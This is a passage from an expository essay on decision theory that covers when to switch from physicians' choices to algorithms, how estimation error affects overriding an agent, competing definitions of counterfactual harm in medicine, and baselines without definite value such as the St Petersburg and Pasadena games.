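The best initiation regime is at least as good as both the baseline and the ordinary algorithm, because both are initiation regimes. The baseline never switches, and the algorithm takes over at the first decision and ignores the physician's intention. The best regime can also be better than both. Suppose a patient needs treatment for two separate problems, and each recovery has utility 1. For the first, the physician notices unrecorded symptoms and succeeds 74% of the time, against 50% for the algorithm. By the second, the records include a test result that the physician tends to overlook, so the algorithm succeeds 80% of the time and the physician 70%. The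 expected utility is 1.44 for the physician alone, 1.30 for the algorithm alone, and 1.54 for following the physician first and then switching to the algorithm.

Medicine already has arrangements like this. Laurendeau and colleagues describe a 1998 trial that compared anticoagulant doses chosen by physicians with doses chosen by a computer. For 79% of the patients in the computer group, physicians chose the doses for the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history. The computer group came closer to the target for blood clotting than the physician group. The trial doesn't show that starting with physicians helped, because no group had the computer choose every patient's doses from the start.

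Estimating the best initiation regime again requires consistency and positivity. It also requires data on patients who follow their physician for a while and then switch. A standard trial has no such patients because it assigns treatments from the first decision, and ordinary records include no patients who switched at random.

| Data | Baseline and ordinary algorithm | Best initiation regime | Best rule using intentions at every decision |
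|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records and a standard trial | Yes | No | No |
| A trial that patients enter at random times, having followed their physicians until then | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trial that records the intended treatment before every decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second design needs more groups of patients. With two decisions and two treatments, a standard trial has 4 possible treatment sequences, and the second design has 7. Some researchers already run trials of this kind within long-term studies that record participants' ordinary care, by offering a treatment to randomly chosen participants.

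Laurendeau and colleagues tested initiation regimes on simulated patients with chronic back pain. They modelled the simulation on a real trial with 630 participants. Patients first receive either the antidepressant duloxetine or a self-care programme, and three months later either exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. The researchers estimated each regime from 1,630 simulated patients and tested it on 20,000 more. With the design in which patients enter the trial at random times, the average scores were as follows, where higher is better:

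| | Physicians left alone | Ordinary algorithm | Best initiation regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 9.80 | 9.88 | 10.10 |
| Modified simulation | 8.64 | 10.55 | 11.23 |

Simulated pain scores can exceed 10, so they are not points on the real trial's 0 to 10 scale. For the second row, the researchers changed how an unrecorded factor alters the treatments' effects. The initiation regime improves on the physicians by only 0.30 in the original simulation and by 2.59 in the modified one. In both, the researchers used statistical models of the correct form, which nobody can be sure of doing with real patients. The results are therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for using these regimes in a clinic.

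### Errors in the estimates

The guarantee applies to the rule that is truly best, but an overseer has to choose a rule using estimates. Stensrud and colleagues estimated regimes from records of 13,011 patients whom UK hospitals had assessed for intensive care. About 86% survived for seven days under the doctors' own decisions. Estimated survival was 93% under the ordinary optimal regime (95% confidence interval 40% to 100%) and 97% under the superoptimal regime (77% to 100%). The superoptimal regime looks better than leaving the doctors alone, but its interval extends below 86%, so it could be worse.

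Choosing whichever rule looks best can fall short of the baseline even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose following a physician cures 52% of patients and doing the opposite cures 48%. An overseer tries each rule on 100 patients and reverses the physician's choices if that cures more. The reversal will look better about 26% of the time by luck. Averaged over many such physicians, the overseer's method cures about 51% of patients, one percentage point less than leaving the physicians alone.

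The overseer could demand stronger evidence and reverse the choices only if doing so cures at least 14 more patients out of 100. That would reduce the chance of a mistaken reversal to less than 1%. But stricter protection against falling below the baseline also makes the overseer stay at the baseline more often, even when reversing the choices would be better. If the reversal really were better by 4 points, the overseer would now adopt it only about 9% of the time.

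Small errors can build up over a sequence of decisions. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, notes that the classical methods for computing optimal policies assume a perfect model of the environment. Kakade and Langford bound the loss when the values are only approximate. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. If the estimates of V are wrong by at most ε, a policy that always chooses the act that looks best can be worse than the old policy by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when γ = 0.9.

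They recommend mixing the two policies instead, so that the agent follows the new policy in a small fraction of its decisions and the old one in the rest. Let R be the largest possible reward, and let 𝔸 be the average advantage of the new policy's acts in the states the old policy leads to. If 𝔸 is positive, using the new policy a fraction (1 − γ)𝔸/4R of the time guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the agent uses the new policy for one decision in 400, and the guaranteed gain is at least 0.00125. The new policy has to be better only on average, not in every state, but the overseer still has to be right that 𝔸 is positive.

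Overruling an agent can also harm some people even when the estimate is correct. A superoptimal regime does no worse on average than the agent within each group that shares the same recorded features and intended treatment, but it can do worse for subgroups that can't be told apart in the records. For example, overruling the physician who is right 70% of the time raises recovery from 62% to 80% among type A patients and lowers it from 62% to 20% among type B patients.

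### Agents who change their intentions

A rule that uses intentions works only as long as they carry the same information as they did in the data. Stensrud and colleagues expect this to depend on what the data showed. Doctors have no reason to change what they intend if they learn that their intended treatments are usually best, but they probably will if they learn that they should do the opposite.

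Suppose the casino's players find out that an overseer is sending them to the machine they did not ask for. If they still want their favourite machine, they can ask for the other one, and the win rate falls from 45% back to the 15% baseline. If they stop caring and name a machine at random, it becomes 30%. The overseer does worst if the players learn from their losses and start to prefer the machine that pays more often. Left alone, they would now win 45% of the time, but the overseer's rule sends them to the other machine, where they win 15% of the time, a third of the new baseline.

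Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended if they had not seen the results. Doctors may find this question hard to answer honestly, let alone accurately. Stensrud and colleagues also suggest showing doctors the recommendation for each treatment they might intend. A doctor whose intention differs from the recommendation can then reconsider without telling anyone. But the doctor makes the final decision, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

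Initiation regimes are less exposed to false reports. Until the switch, the patient receives whatever treatment the physician names, so a physician who named the wrong one would have to give it. After the switch, physicians no longer report their intentions. They may still change how they practise before the switch if they know it is coming.

An overseer can detect such changes by continuing to leave a random share of cases alone. If one casino player in ten still chose freely, the overseer would see those players' win rate rise from 15% to 45% and know to stop reversing everyone else's choices.

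## Does an intervention that raises the average still harm anyone?

An intervention that raises the average can still harm some people, because the average reflects benefits minus harms. Suppose that, out of every 100 patients, treatment X saves 20 who would have died without it and kills 10 who would have lived. Treatment Y saves 10 and kills nobody. Both leave 10 more patients alive than no treatment would, so they have the same expected utility if only survival matters. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one will still prefer Y.

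### Expected benefit minus expected harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happens to a person after an act with what would have happened to the same person after a default act. Let u be the person's utility after the act and u₀ their utility after the default. Then

benefit = max(0, u − u₀)

harm = max(0, u₀ − u)

If u is larger, the benefit is u − u₀ and the harm is zero. If u₀ is larger, the benefit is zero and the harm is u₀ − u. Either way, benefit minus harm equals u − u₀. Averaging over everything the evaluator is unsure of gives

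E[benefit] − E[harm] = E[u] after the act − E[u] after the default

The default can be a policy instead of a single act, such as leaving the system alone. The expected utility of that policy is the antecedent expected utility, and an intervention's gain over it is the intervention's expected benefit minus its expected harm. An evaluator who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of expected harm if the expected benefit is even slightly larger.

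Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | | |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The figure of 10% is based on the assumptions that treatment 2 kills through an allergy and that patients with the allergy are as likely as anyone else to survive untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. To model this preference, they subtract λ times the expected harm from expected utility, where λ measures aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

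Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice has made an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. If its penalty is large enough to rule out multiplying the investment, it cancels the investment instead. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once λ is above about 12, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off.

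Penalising harm can also change which dose is recommended. Richens and colleagues used a model based on trials of the drug aripiprazole and found a dose that caused 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose and was only 2% less effective. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same person would respond to different doses, which the trials could not test.

### What a trial can show about harm

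Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Suppose that 50 of the 100 patients would survive untreated. In a randomised trial of either X or Y, 50% would survive without treatment and 60% with it.

Let p₀ be the share of patients who survive untreated and p₁ the share who survive with treatment. A patient whom the treatment kills would have survived untreated and dies with treatment, so the share killed can't exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. If survival falls, the share killed must be at least as large as the fall. Therefore

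max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share killed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For X and Y, the trial shows only that the treatment kills between 0% and 40% of patients. The share it saves is always 10 percentage points higher than the share it kills, so it saves between 10% and 50%.

Information about patients can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) applies these bounds separately to people with different recorded features, and proves that the data can't support tighter ones. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) studies bounds that come from dividing patients into groups. Suppose half the patients carry a gene, and treatment raises survival from 20% to 60% among carriers but lowers it from 80% to 60% among non-carriers. Overall survival rises from 50% to 60%. But the treatment kills up to 20% of carriers and 20% to 40% of non-carriers, so it kills 10% to 30% of all patients.

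The same method applies to the perfect diagnostic test that would raise the physician's recovery rate from 74% to 80%. Out of 1,000 patients, the test changes the treatment of the 100 whom the physician would have misdiagnosed, and their recovery rate rises from 20% to 80%. Up to 20 of them might have recovered with the wrong treatment but not with the right one. The test therefore helps between 60 and 80 patients and harms between 0 and 20.

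### Preemption and failure to benefit

Richens and colleagues base their definition on philosophers' counterfactual comparative account, which says that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley (not the Bradley who wrote about desirability) raised two serious objections to this account. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern illustrate them with stories about Batman in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022).

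One objection concerns preemption, in which one cause does damage that a second cause would otherwise have done. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe.

The other concerns failures to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with clearer concepts.

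Preemption is less of a problem for an evaluator who is choosing what to do. Preventing the heart attack would not have saved Batman, and a comparison with the baseline shows this. Preemption causes difficulty when we want to know what harmed him, for example to assign blame.

Richens and colleagues handle the case of Batman's golf clubs by treating Batman keeping them as the default. For preemption, they measure harm along only some of the causal paths from an act to its outcome. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. If we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, Bob would still have his clubs if Alice had not taken them, so Alice harmed him.

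The causal structure doesn't determine which paths count, so someone has to decide. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues judge them differently. They consider the theft harmful because they judge it by its direct effect, but they don't consider the shooting harmful because they judge it by its total effect.

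### Default utilities

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default act. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's actual utility is below the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

One tests for causation by changing the event, and may hold some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because the heart attack had already killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. Being alive is a reasonable default for Batman, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin were Batman's caddie and received new clubs every season, his default would include clubs, and Batman would have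 harmed him by keeping them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

The drawback of this approach is that someone has to justify the default. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it and accept that reasonable people will disagree. The choice can reverse a recommendation, as in an example from their *Quantifying Harm* (2022). A patient can take medication, which guarantees a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the patient dies. Suppose the risk of death is 10% and any shortfall from the default counts as harm.

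| | Expected utility | Expected harm if the default is 1 | Expected harm if the default is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Surgery causes less harm than the medication if the default is 1, which suits a patient who finds anything less than full health unacceptable. If the default is 0.5, which suits a patient who has grown used to the medication, then the medication causes less harm than surgery.

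Beckers and colleagues also disagree with Richens and colleagues about the two treatments for the deadly disease. They calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of those. They calculate that treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that if the default is no treatment, treating nobody harms nobody, so someone trying to minimise harm would treat nobody rather than use treatment 2. That is true, but Richens and colleagues don't minimise harm alone. On their measure, treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treating nobody is better only if λ is above 3.

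Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures harm against a placebo, not against the best treatment for each patient. They also offer a counterexample to the definition with a default utility. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so the officer's decision made no difference. But if we hold fixed that the other sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

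### Should harm count for more than benefit?

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, argue that under "do no harm", killing a patient who would have lived is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one. Beckers and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Adding up utilities seems to favour killing him. They argue that if everyone's default is their present state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. This seems too quick, because the five patients will also fall below their present state of health when they die, and Billy's organs would have saved them. Sparing Billy harms nobody only if the default for the five is death, and that default needs its own justification.

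Giving extra weight to harm can lead to more deaths. If a death that treatment X causes counts more than twice as much as a death it prevents, a policy-maker should reject X even when Y is unavailable, and 10 more patients in every 100 will die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, write that under such policies, "in general, more people will die". A defender can reply that some deaths are morally worse than others, but Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody can tell which deaths those are. Of the 40 patients who die after receiving X, 10 would have lived without it and 30 would have died anyway, and no observation will distinguish the two groups. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend ordinary expected utility.

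Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative called interventionist harm. A treatment harms a patient in this sense if it lowers expected utility for people who share the patient's known, relevant features. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected that this definition can miss harm, and gave an example in which a drug raises men's survival in a trial from 21% to 49%. Ordinary records show that 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves. Together, the two sources imply the following:

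| | Share of men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would refuse the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Giving every man the drug would kill 21% of them, all of whom would have refused it and lived if given the choice. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that an evaluator can detect this harm by comparing averages among men with the same intention. They prove that, with two treatments and two outcomes, trial data combined with ordinary records show that a treatment must harm someone if and only if they show that it makes some group with the same intention worse off on average. An evaluator can avoid that harm by treating the group differently. Here, the best policy is to let the men choose.

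The proof doesn't settle how to weigh harm that is possible but unproven. In the trial of X or Y, neither method can show that the treatment kills anyone, but someone who gives extra weight to harm may still refuse it because it might kill 40% of patients.

### Is extra weight on harm coherent?

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) tests the idea of weighing harm from an intervention more heavily than benefit, using a choice between two guns. One has a 1/6 chance of killing you and the other 1/7, and the results are independent. Switching to the safer gun saves your life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills you with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If being killed by the switch counts twice as much as being saved by it, the value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. Under this rule you should therefore keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

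Gelman and Mikhaeil think the same rule is more reasonable if the risks come from lasting differences between people. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the seventh with a different, independent condition. Changing antidotes would sacrifice particular people whom the old one would have saved. For the guns, they would work out each gun's survival chance before applying the extra weight. The switch then scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also argues that an account of counterfactuals should not assume that everything is determined in advance.

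Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that minimising harm can lead round in a circle. They rank the outcomes of latent tuberculosis from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects), and imagine three options:

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
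| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A clinic that changes treatment whenever this helps at least as many patients as it harms will end up using weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Expected utility can't produce such a cycle, and here it ranks all three options equally.

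The cycle depends on changing the default at each step. If the default is always no treatment, each option has a single score for harm, and single scores can't form a cycle. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give a more general defence by proving that preferences about harm can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, if an outcome includes what would have happened under the other acts. Violations can appear when we describe outcomes only by what actually happened. Koch and colleagues also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is ambiguous, because an equivalent way of writing the original rule again leads to choosing the more dangerous gun.

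Koch and colleagues argue that the numbers from the roulette example look reasonable in a different setting. Suppose a judge can release people before trial or impose bail, and 5/6 of those released and 6/7 of those on bail would avoid rearrest. If each person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of people and causes it for about 12%. A judge might prefer release because harm by the state seems worse than a failure to prevent crime. The proof shows that this judge can be consistent, but not that the judge is right to give harm extra weight.

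The harm remains difficult to measure. Koch and colleagues report that the expected value of a counterfactual utility can be calculated from separate data on each act only if the utility is a sum of parts, each depending on the outcome of one act. With only two acts, such a utility always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility. So an evaluator choosing between one intervention and leaving the system alone can't estimate a penalty for harm from a trial of the two, and has to rely on bounds or further assumptions.

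Ben-Michael and colleagues use bounds and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most an evaluator could lose by not choosing the better policy. Suppose a death that the treatment causes counts twice as much as one it prevents. In the trial where survival rises from 50% to 60%, treating everyone could be anywhere from 0.1 better to 0.3 worse than treating no one, depending on how many patients the treatment kills. Withholding it risks a loss of at most 0.1, so an evaluator following this rule would withhold the treatment, even if it is Y, which kills nobody.

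## When does the baseline have no definite value?

E[u] can lack a definite value even if the evaluator has a probability for every act. Utilities may grow so fast that their average is infinite or depends on the order in which we add them up. The evaluator's evidence may also be too limited to support a single set of probabilities. Even then, it can be clear how much better or worse an intervention would make things.

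### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the best-known example in 1713. In the modern version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the player receives a utility of 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every possible prize is finite, and the player gets 4 or less three times in four. But someone who maximises expected utility should give up any finite amount to play.

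Jeffrey replied that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Hájek points out that the evaluator would have to be certain that the offer is false, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is genuine has infinite expected utility. If the hospital administrator thinks there is such a chance that the clinic's next patient will get to play, the baseline rises from 0.74 to infinity, and so does the expected utility of every intervention that leaves the chance in place. The administrator can then no longer rank the perfect diagnostic test above leaving the physician alone, or the order to treat everyone below it.

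### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004) describes a game with no expected utility, not even an infinite one. In this game, called the Pasadena game, a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even.

| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
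| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

If we add the numbers in the last row from left to right, the total approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. But suppose we take two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

The right-hand side comes from working out 1 − 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 and so on. Each of its terms is half the matching term in the original series, so the total is now about 0.35.

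We can reach any other total in a similar way. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below 100, and repeat. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total settles at 100.

The game's value shouldn't depend on the order in which its payoffs are listed, even if the order of the flips seems natural. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoff for each number of flips on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order, which doesn't change the game.

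Now suppose that a system left alone leads to the Pasadena game with probability ε, and otherwise has an expected utility of v. The baseline is

E[u] = (1 − ε)v + ε × (value of the Pasadena game)

For any number T, the Pasadena terms can be ordered to add up to [T − (1 − ε)v]/ε, which makes the baseline T. Even if v is 0.74 and ε is one in a trillion, the baseline can come out as 0.74, 100 or −100, depending on the order. An intervention that replaced the whole prospect with a guaranteed 0.80 would be neither above the baseline nor below it. In an example from Hájek and Michael Smithson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diner who gives the game even the slightest probability can't choose between pizza and Chinese food.

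The philosopher Mark Colyvan once argued that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover rebut this argument in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). Even if Colyvan was right, the diner would still need a way to choose dinner.

### Comparing outcomes state by state

Colyvan later proposed comparing two options in each state of the world before taking an average. His relative expectation of option f over option g is

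Σₛ P(s) [u(f, s) − u(g, s)]

Suppose the Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game however many flips there are. Both have infinite expected utility, so standard theory treats them as equally good. The relative expectation of Petrograd over St Petersburg is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1

Adding 1 to every payoff in the Pasadena game gives the Altadena game, which is likewise better than Pasadena by 1. An option can also be better overall without being better in every state. If Petrograd paid 1 less than St Petersburg, instead of 1 more, when the first heads came on the 100th flip, its relative expectation would still be almost exactly 1.

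This method keeps a remote possibility from making every comparison undefined. If the perfect diagnostic test doesn't affect whether a patient plays the Pasadena game, or with what result, the difference is zero in the states where the patient plays. In the remaining states the test adds 0.06 on average, so its relative expectation over leaving the physician alone is 0.06 minus a trillionth of 0.06.

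The method fails if the intervention would stop the game from happening. The difference in payoff between playing the Pasadena game and not playing is the game's own payoff, which has no definite average. The method can also fail if the intervention changes the chance of a St Petersburg game. Suppose one option gives the player a free St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on the second flip, and another does so if it comes on the third. The first option is twice as likely to lead to the free game, but calculating the expected difference between the options gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

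In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham points out two more limits of relative expectation. The first is that each state must have the same probability under both options. An evaluator who uses causal expected utilities can meet this condition by choosing states that the intervention doesn't affect. The second limit is harder to avoid. If the Altadena and Pasadena games use separate coins, each state combines a result from each coin, and the differences no longer have a definite sum. Yet the Altadena game still seems better than the Pasadena game in this case.

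Meacham's solution is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare outcomes at the same percentile. Altadena then beats Pasadena by 1 whether or not they share a coin. But the solution has a surprising consequence if, after a St Petersburg game, the player can bet the prize at double or nothing on a fair coin.

| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the player keeps the prize | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
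| Probability if the player always bets it | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The two plans differ only in that planning to keep the prize gives a half chance of 2 where the other plan gives a half chance of 0. Planning to keep the prize is therefore better by 1, even though the bet is fair for every prize the player could win. Meacham accepts this result and concludes that some principles that hold for finite gambles fail for infinite ones.

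### Long-run averages and limits on utility

Another approach is to give the Pasadena game a value of its own. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran bases this value on the average payoff over many plays. If the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average is almost certain to be close to ln 2, which Easwaran calls the game's weak expectation. The game has no strong expectation, which would require the average to converge as play continues forever. A player who could decide after each play whether to continue could almost certainly make any profit they liked.

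If we accept weak expectations, a baseline that includes a small chance of the Pasadena game has a definite value again. But an evaluator often faces a situation only once, and Alexander (2011) argues in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Some games also have no weak expectation. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, the player gains or loses n + 1 with probability 1/[n(n + 1)], gaining if n is odd and losing if n is even. The products of probability and payoff are the same as in the Pasadena game, but large payoffs are so much more likely that the average never becomes predictable. Easwaran later proposed averaging only the payoffs below a certain size and then raising the limit, which gives the Arroyo game a value.

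A simpler remedy is to hold that utility is bounded. If no outcome has a utility above M or below −M, the baseline must lie between those limits, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. Sprenger and Heesen recommend this over Easwaran's approach in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*. The continuity axiom, one of the standard axioms of expected utility, also supports it. According to this axiom, if B is better than A and worse than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C were itself a gamble of infinite value, this would be false, because any chance of C would be better than B, and having no chance of C would just mean getting A, which is worse than B.

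A limit on utility is plausible for money, since a person with ten million dollars may have little use for another ten million, but it is less plausible for other people's lives. Suppose that saving n thousand lives has a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which never reaches 1. Saving ten thousand lives for certain then has a utility of about 0.999, while a 99% chance of saving a million has an expected utility of about 0.99. An evaluator with these utilities would choose to save the ten thousand.

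Hájek raises a different problem with requiring desirabilities to be bounded. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities if desirabilities are bounded. So if rationality required a bound, nobody's preferences could determine precise probabilities.

Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that we disregard anything with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 disregards a similar chance of dying within a day. His rule would remove the administrator's one-in-a-trillion worry. But it would also have us disregard every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards, since each has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, even though one of them is certain to occur. Nicholas Smith's modern version lets the threshold vary between decisions, so that an evaluator need not ignore half a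 million separate one-in-a-million risks.

### A range of baselines

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any particular probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger reaches into a bag and takes out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers and economists represent this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability functions, each consistent with the evidence. Each function gives its own expected utility for leaving the system alone, so the baseline becomes a range.

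Suppose a village's harvest has a utility of 100 if the rains come and 0 if they fail. An aid worker has no idea how likely the rains are, so the probability p that they come could be anything from 0 to 1. The baseline is 100p, which ranges from 0 to 100. A gift of tools would add 1 whether or not the rains come. With the gift, expected utility is 100p + 1, which ranges from 1 to 101.

The aid worker can tell that the gift would help, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely, because it adds exactly 1 to the expected utility under every probability function in the set. Subtracting one range from the other would hide this, because it allows a different p on each side. The difference could then be anything from 1 − 100 = −99, which compares a dry year with the gift to a wet year without it, to 101 − 0 = 101. The aid worker should subtract first, using the same p on both sides, and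 then look at the range.

Petrograd is better than St Petersburg by 1 for a similar reason. In each case the level has no definite value but the difference does, because the intervention doesn't change what makes the level indefinite. The prizes that give both games infinite expected value cancel when we take the difference, and so do the unknown chances of rain. Not knowing the level matters little, since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

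### When the difference is a range too

Suppose the aid worker could instead replace the village's usual seed. A variety that needs plenty of rain would add 5 if the rains came and lose 5 if they failed. A drought-tolerant variety would do the reverse.

| Option | Expected utility | Range | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the village alone | 100p | 0 to 100 | |
| Give tools | 100p + 1 | 1 to 101 | +1 |
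| Thirsty seed | 110p − 5 | −5 to 105 | −5 to +5 |
| Hardy seed | 90p + 5 | 5 to 95 | −5 to +5 |

The probability functions now disagree about whether either seed would improve matters, so the aid worker needs a further rule.

A cautious rule called Γ-maximin judges each option by its lowest expected utility. Compared with leaving the village alone, it rejects the thirsty seed (−5 against 0) and accepts the hardy seed (5 against 0). Judging options by their highest expected utility accepts the thirsty seed and rejects the hardy one. Both rules treat the seeds differently, even though their differences from the baseline have the same range, because the hardy seed helps most when the village is worst off. If the aid worker applied the cautious rule to those differences, both seeds would score −5 and the village would keep its usual seed. The cautious rule therefore favours leaving things alone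 when applied to differences in a way it does not when applied to the expected utilities themselves.

Other rules are less extreme. One takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities, and it ranks the thirsty seed above the usual one if the highest has a weight above one half. Another takes a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility on a best guess about the probabilities. If the aid worker's best guess is that the rains will come with probability 0.7, the thirsty seed adds 2 on that guess, but the rule ranks it above the usual seed only if the best guess has a weight above 5/7.

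Other rules sort options into permissible and impermissible without giving each a score. According to maximality, an option is impermissible only if some alternative is better on every probability function. The aid worker may then plant the thirsty seed or leave the village alone. If the aid worker can also give tools, though, doing nothing is impermissible, because giving tools is better by 1 on every probability function.

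A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best on at least one function. The two rules can differ when there are three options. Suppose planting half the land with thirsty seed brings an extra loss of 1 in utility, so that it changes expected utility by 5p − 3.5. Planting half is better than leaving the village alone if p is above 0.7, and better than planting thirsty seed everywhere if p is below 0.3, so maximality permits it. But it is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility forbids it.

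Interval dominance rules out an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. It would permit the aid worker to withhold the tools, because the range for withholding them (0 to 100) overlaps the range for providing them (1 to 101). This seems wrong if the tools cost nothing. It happens because the rule compares levels of expected utility and doesn't take into account the definite difference between them.

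### Does cluelessness justify leaving things alone?

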